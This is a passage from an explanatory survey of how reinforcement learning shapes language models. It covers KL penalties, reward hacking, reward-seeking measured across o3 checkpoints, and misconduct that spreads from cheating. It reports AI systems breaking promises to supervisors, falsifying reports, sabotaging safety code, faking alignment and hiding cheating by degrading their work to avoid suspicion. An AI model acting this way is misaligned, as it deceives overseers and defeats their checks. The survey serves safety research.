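They also note a gap in the reasoning behind the penalty. Training makes human behaviour likely under the predictor, and the penalty keeps the agent's behaviour likely under it too, but neither makes the agent's behaviour likely for humans. If people never do something and the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that matches the predictor does it about once in a thousand runs. Its divergence from the predictor is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite.

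To test part of this, the researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to take over the teacher's lines. Its reward was a separate sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A fixed penalty had proved hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-scoring strategy or never started learning, so they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

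With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had fallen silent, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so the teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty replies and almost none after that. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the limit. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same pattern but kept it up less reliably.

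GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. A budget of 10 nats is enough to take a behaviour from one in 22,000 conversations to every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you".

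The experiment confirms that a few nats of divergence from the base model at the start can be enough to change an agent's behaviour lastingly. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, empty replies became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat one, so a lower average divergence per token did not mean more normal behaviour. The test gives less support to the more alarming part of the theory, which links a behaviour's simplicity to its maximising reward. Silence is a simple pattern in text for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues say that they did not verify this part and that both the predictor and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

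One proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor. It considers a set of plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. It assigns the leftover probability to asking for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent close to this predictor is at least as close to the humans. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor for a large model.

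### Rare but enormous errors in the reward

The shortcut in the table earns a reward of at most 1. If a flawed reward can occasionally be enormous, the agent needs even less KL to exploit it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under, say, a bell curve.

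Suppose that, under the base model, the reward error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of 10^-9. A policy that raises this to 1% increases the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of an error above a million from 10^-18 to one in 100,000 gains at least as much reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. By favouring ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can keep the same gain in reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Such a policy is no more useful than the base model, because almost all of its runs are unchanged.

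Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the base model in KL divergence. With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the reward's error is also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty enough makes the optimal policy arbitrarily useful.

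Their measurements of two open reward models, which score text by predicted human preference, mostly suggest that the scores have light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the base model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny share of possible texts and think the assumption of independence probably fails in practice.

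A reward of 0 or 1 for passing tests cannot have a heavy tail, so this failure does not affect most of the training described so far. It matters more for an agent rewarded with trading profits, because returns are heavy-tailed and clipping them would teach the agent to ignore huge losses.

### Whether current training keeps the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described every leading language model as trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. Published recipes now vary. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* included the penalty, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that successful reasoning recipes such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero omit it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses no penalty in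 most runs and a coefficient of 0.0001 in its longest ones. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory.

Training recipes for agents also differ in their KL penalty. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) sets β to 0.01 for agents that use terminals, graphical interfaces and other tools, and *Clearing the FoG* (2026) sets it to 0.03 for agents that search a database of facts. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over long contexts, uses clipping but no KL term.

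Developers who keep the penalty often do so to stabilise training. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces and found that their choices became much less varied without a penalty. With a small penalty, scores on recorded steps also predicted success on live tasks better. This makes tests more informative, which is a modest safety benefit.

The penalty's effect depends on its reference model as well as its strength. In *Clearing the FoG* the reference is a fine-tuned model, so the penalty does not count changes made between pretraining and that model. Some recipes update the reference model during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises its GRPO baseline for departing from the model that generated the current batch, which limits the change in each round but not the total change. If each round could at most double a trajectory's probability, 100 rounds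 could still multiply it by 2^100, or about 10^30.

### Closeness without a penalty

A model trained with reinforcement learning may stay close to its starting model even without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on outside answers in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The two methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of the models' performance on older tasks, while fine-tuning often reduced it sharply.

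The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting and trained models. Reinforcement learning seems to keep this divergence small because the model learns from its own outputs. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did, while one that trained on outside examples of both right and wrong answers drifted as supervised fine-tuning did. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning tends to disturb a model less than imitating outside text does.

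But Shenfeld and colleagues measure closeness only on prompts from the new task, and their best predictor of forgetting is a KL divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs. Behaviour that the starting model almost never produces has little effect on that average. If the rate of a harmful behaviour rose from 10^-9 to 11%, this KL would increase by only about 0.12 nats, whereas averaging over the trained model's outputs would give an increase of about 2 nats. Changes on other kinds of prompt would not count at all.

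They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the starting model restricted to its successful runs, so each of those runs becomes 1/s times as likely, where s is the original success rate. For a task the model already solves in 10% of attempts, C is 10, and the density-ratio guarantee is strong. For the database agent, C is 10^20, so the closest successful policy can still be very far from the starting model.

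The proof treats training as a series of exact projections onto the nearest suitable policy. These projections keep equally rewarded behaviours in their original proportions, so a cheat that made up 1% of successes would remain at 1%. Small gradient steps on a softmax do not keep those proportions, as in the lock-in example.

Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models. Their tests of forgetting covered ordinary skills, such as following instructions, writing code and opening a drawer, so a harm that arises only in long agent runs could become common without changing the test scores.

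## Which general habits training spreads across tasks

In the lock-in and hitchhiking examples, a trait spread because it accompanied success on one kind of task. Developers usually mix many kinds of task in one run, such as mathematics, coding and web search, and each has its own tricks for earning reward. Training reinforces a habit that helps a little on every kind of task across the whole mix, so the habit can become common before the model learns the tricks that would have made it unnecessary.

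Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe this kind of competition in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The model's basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Betley (2026) quotes this definition in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. Patterns that correlate with high reward gain influence over the AI's actions, and other patterns lose it.

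Most of the research concerns reward-seeking, which is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes the two with examples. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice cheating on a test is seeking reward without hacking it.

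### One general habit against many local tricks

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, gives a toy model of when reward-seeking should win. On each task, the model's average reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

The *propensity* p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward. The average reward is s for those attempts and l for the others. The post calls l the local skill because it comes from tricks that may work on only one task. The *skill gap* is s − l, and when it is positive, reasoning about reward currently helps.

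The *learnability* of reward-seeking or of a local trick is how fast the model gets better at it with practice, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking starts out rare, so the model gets little practice at it. On a single task, it can still win if it starts with a large advantage and the local tricks are slow to learn, or, even without that advantage, if the model gets better at it very quickly. Otherwise the model becomes just as skilled at the local tricks, and nothing pushes its propensity for reward-seeking any higher. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training situation and never represent reward.

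With many tasks, the results also depend on *transfer*, which is how much learning on one task carries over to others. If all the tasks are alike, the post's equations reduce to those for one task, with learning rates that grow with the number of tasks. So when reward-seeking transfers well and local tricks hardly transfer, each extra task makes the model learn reward-seeking faster but barely changes how fast it learns the tricks.

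A simpler calculation shows why this produces a threshold. Suppose a habit starts at one in 10,000 attempts on every task, and attempts that use it succeed 40 percentage points more often than the rest. On each task, the local tricks close that gap evenly over 1,000 updates. A change in the habit's frequency carries over fully to every other task, and the tricks don't carry over at all. Under the plain policy gradient with a step size of 0.1, each update raises the habit's log-odds by 0.2 × p(1−p) × gap. While the habit is rare, these small rises add up to

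1/p(start) − 1/p(end) ≈ 0.2 × (the sum of the gap over all updates on all tasks)

One task adds 0.4 × 1,000 / 2 = 200 to that sum, which lowers 1/p by 40. Since 1/p starts at 10,000, the habit needs about 250 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Share of attempts using the habit after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.017% |
| 200 | 0.05% |
| 240 | 0.25% |
| 250 | 7% |
| 253 | 99% |

A habit ten times rarer would need about 2,500 tasks. On logarithmic axes, the number of tasks needed falls in a straight line as the starting frequency rises. *Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight line in its fuller model too, and calls the smallest sufficient number of tasks the *critical diversity*. A developer who tested for the more common habit after training on 200 tasks would have little warning that 53 more would be enough to spread it.

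The threshold depends on the update rule as well as on variety. Under the multiplicative rule from the earlier example, a single task would be enough, because the log-odds need to rise by only 9.2 and would rise by 0.1 × 200 = 20.

### How far to trust the toy model

The post also reports simulations of tasks that differ from one another. Each task is a random point in an abstract space, nearby tasks share more learning than distant ones, and starting skills and learnability vary. With up to 10,000 tasks and three ways of scattering them, reward-seeking again rose with variety, provided reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. The slopes are more meaningful than the absolute numbers of tasks, because the simulations rescaled the distances to keep the thresholds in a convenient range.

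*Physics of RL* explicitly assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that reward-seeking is a single quantity, and that transfer from different tasks adds up linearly. It also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve attempts that reason about reward. The post calls this last assumption probably unrealistic, since a model that has learned to program can use that skill whatever its reasons. Allowing for this transfer would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

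One reader objected that the mathematical model leaves out the drawbacks of reasoning about the grader. If such reasoning only adds a layer on top of skills the AI needs anyway, training may do better to improve those skills directly. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. This seems to me the more serious problem for forecasting from the model, because the same mathematics implies that varied tasks would favour checking one's work, reading instructions carefully and planning ahead. Which habit spreads most depends on skill gaps and transfer rates that nobody had measured when the post appeared. The post proposes measuring them in small language models built for the purpose, and describes existing training runs as hopelessly difficult to analyse.

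### Variety when the amount of training is fixed

In the example above, adding tasks also added training, but variety matters even when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose the developer can run 200,000 updates. With 100 tasks, each gets 2,000 updates, so the local tricks close the gap halfway through and the gaps sum to 20,000. With 400 tasks, each gets only 500, so the habit still has a 20-point advantage at the end and the gaps sum to 60,000. The habit needs a sum of about 50,000, so it takes over with 400 tasks but stays rare with 100.

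Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) makes this prediction more generally: for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research wrote the paper, which introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several training pipelines and models.

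The Price equation gives the total change in a trait, but separating the pressures behind that change would help a developer decide how to respond. If cheating rises from 2% to 5% of attempts, a faulty checker might be rewarding cheating on coding tasks, or mathematics tasks might be rewarding a hasty style of work that brings cheating with it. Repairing the checker would help only in the first case. Explaining a past change is easier than forecasting one. When Soubki and colleagues froze the lower layers of a model and tracked its internal features, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it later moved, but the size of the movement varied between features.

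### Reward-seeking at successive stages of an o3 run

A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what the model believes about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

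To implant a belief, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. They chose this over stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. The documents described what various parties prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

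Telling a model only about the grader gave ambiguous results, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy was told that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops, and the other was told the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions shows whose preference the model follows. Other versions replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, and two further style choices served as checks.

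They applied the method to intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over three style choices and 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. These pairs served as a control, because if later checkpoints had simply absorbed documents better, every gap should have grown.

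Results on a harmless coding style are weak evidence about serious misconduct, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish the task without it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
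|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its conduct. It kept its word most of the time when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This is a weak form of honesty, because it depended on the model thinking that good behaviour would score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, describes the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

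To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The grader gap was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

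The evidence for a trend is good within this one run, although its strength varied between tests. The models did not always recall the implanted beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured one party. Some models also recognised the conflict as a test and chose the user because they expected graders to reward that. The run shows what happened as this model received more reinforcement learning, but not whether variety, the amount of training or the model's growing knowledge of its own situation caused it.

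Evidence from other models' internal activity is consistent with the trend. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

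A contributor to the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would tamper with its own reward signal if it could, and thinks it aims to solve the task only in certain coding contexts. The contributor still expects reinforcement learning to push sufficiently capable models partly towards seeking whatever training selects for.

### The attempt to find the same effect in Olmo 3

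*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, but its code, documents and outputs are public, so other researchers can check them.

The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the result. OpenAI's run trained a frontier model and left out safety training. Olmo 3 is a smaller model that had learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers before reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues compared several points within one long run, whereas the Olmo experiment compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. If reward-seeking needs a lot of varied training, Olmo may not have had enough. It is also possible that the documents did not implant the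 beliefs firmly enough to influence the model's coding.

Olmo's reinforcement learning did affect a related trait. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks how often the model says that it may be in a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining. It rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, collapsed when it learned from pairs of answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. A model must notice a test before it can play to the grader, but it can notice one without playing to the grader.

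### When reinforced cheating spreads to other misconduct

Reinforcing reward hacking can spread habits that were never rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through either invented documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

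The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research. The training reward covered none of this conduct, so the misbehaviour must have spread through something that the cheating and the other misconduct had in common.

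Three measures worked against the wider misconduct. The first was to stop the model from hacking its rewards. The second was to make its safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chat prompts had produced good behaviour in chat, but the misconduct persisted when the model worked as an agent. The third, and most surprising, was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to hack its rewards, but the wider misconduct mostly did not appear. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy, because later work found that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

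MacDiarmid and colleagues had to supply knowledge of the hacks, so their experiment does not show how often a model would discover them in ordinary training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports the same spread in open models, including Olmo-7B, so it is not limited to Anthropic's models or environments. The worst examples came from models that learned of the hacks through the prompt, but some of the models that learned of them from documents misbehaved more often overall. An Olmo model can therefore pick up broad misconduct from reinforced cheating, even though vigji found no sign that ordinary training had made Olmo 3 a reward-seeker.

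### When reinforced good conduct spreads

The same mathematics of amplification applies to good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In one kind of scenario, the model has to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning run and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training but none of this material.

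The model with the added material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, on topics including deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and health. If each benchmark were an independent coin toss, this many improvements would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Many of the benchmarks measure related things, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

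Jagadeesh and colleagues also varied the subject matter of the training. A model trained in these traits only through health conversations improved on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. A model whose training excluded health and science still improved on health tests. Earlier studies found that harmful behaviour spreads in a similar way, since training on bad medical advice makes a model misbehave in general.

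The improvements also survived some attempts to undo them. Prompts to adopt a harmful character affected the trained model less than the comparison model, while both responded equally well to prompts for helpful health answers. After fine-tuning on misleading medical advice, the trained model's general conduct held up far better than that of a model without the training. The fine-tuning comparison is weaker because that other model had undergone no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the resistance.

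In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 GRPO steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt. They got much weaker results on two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that the models had less room for improvement.

The o3 results suggest that these successes could come from a model learning to work out what graders like. Such a model would also score well on tests of honesty and restraint, because graders like those things, so benchmarks alone cannot distinguish it from an honest one. The resistance to harmful prompts is better evidence that the training changed something lasting, but applying Højmark and colleagues' method to a model trained this way would be a more direct test.

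### Habits or characters

In the toy models, a habit spreads because it is useful on many tasks. Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, conduct spreads for a different reason. If later training mostly refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, reinforcing an act also reinforces the kind of character who would do it. In human writing, people who cheat at work are more likely to be dishonest in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat may take on the rest of that character too.

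Inoculation prompting is the best evidence for this view. The model performs the same hacks and earns the same rewards with or without permission, so cheating is equally useful in both cases, but permission changes what the cheating implies about the character. Someone who breaks a rule when asked to, as part of an exercise, need not be dishonest. Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity, in which the features that represent characters' traits in ordinary text are also active when the assistant displays those traits. The small experiment with Alice and Bob fits too, since rewarding Alice's correct answers also spread her refusals.

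Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character explains everything the model does, or whether the network beneath it could acquire goals of its own. They are also unsure whether the character-based account will remain accurate as developers apply much more training after pretraining.

The main objection rests on the second doubt. A little reinforcement mostly selects among familiar characters, and that selection explains a lot of the model's conduct. But small changes can build up over much more reinforcement into conduct that fits no character in human writing, much as the agents in earlier sections assembled procedures that their starting models almost never produced. The o3 checkpoints may be an example, because their attention to graders kept growing over the run. A defender of the persona view could reply that human writing is full of people who work to please an examiner, so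 a model that does the same has still taken on a familiar character.

An informal experiment shows both selection and its limits. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different results. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one presented itself as a guardian angel of China, and others awarded themselves top marks inside their answers. Most of these are recognisable characters, and which one took over seems to have depended on chance. But some runs ended in strings of hyphenated nonsense, which is hard to describe as a character.

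If training worked mainly by choosing characters, a theory of character should predict which traits change together. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports a contest to predict how fine-tuning a model towards or away from each of 24 tendencies would change the others. Entries were scored by rank correlation, with a practical ceiling of about 0.85. When blank predictions counted as zero, an entry based on human psychology came first with 0.30, and one called PersonaAxes tied for last with 0.19. Human psychology therefore predicts something about how traits spread, but leaves most of it unexplained. The contest tested fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning could have different effects.

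The two accounts are compatible to some degree. *Persona features*, the internal patterns that a model uses to simulate characters, can be the habits that training selects. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* takes this view and adds that exploration determines which motivations are exposed to reward. A developer who accepts it would care about the reasons a model gives itself early in training as well as its actions, because rewarding a good action done for a bad reason reinforces both.

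### Agents that run for a long time

A general habit can affect an agent's conduct at many points in a long run. If an agent takes an improper shortcut at 2% of the points where one is available, and meets 100 such points in a run, it will take at least one in about 87% of runs. Reward-seeking is a further problem because it no longer keeps an agent's conduct in line with what the developers want when no grader is present, or when the agent believes that none is.

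Højmark and colleagues cite two cases of suspicious conduct in recent agents. In a test by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained answers without permission and then made its own solution slightly worse to avoid suspicion. The cause in training is unclear from either case. The conduct could come from reward-seeking, a narrower habit of cheating on tests, or a character the model learned in pretraining. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeated measurements on checkpoints from the training run. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish such checkpoints for these models, though Olmo's developers do for theirs.
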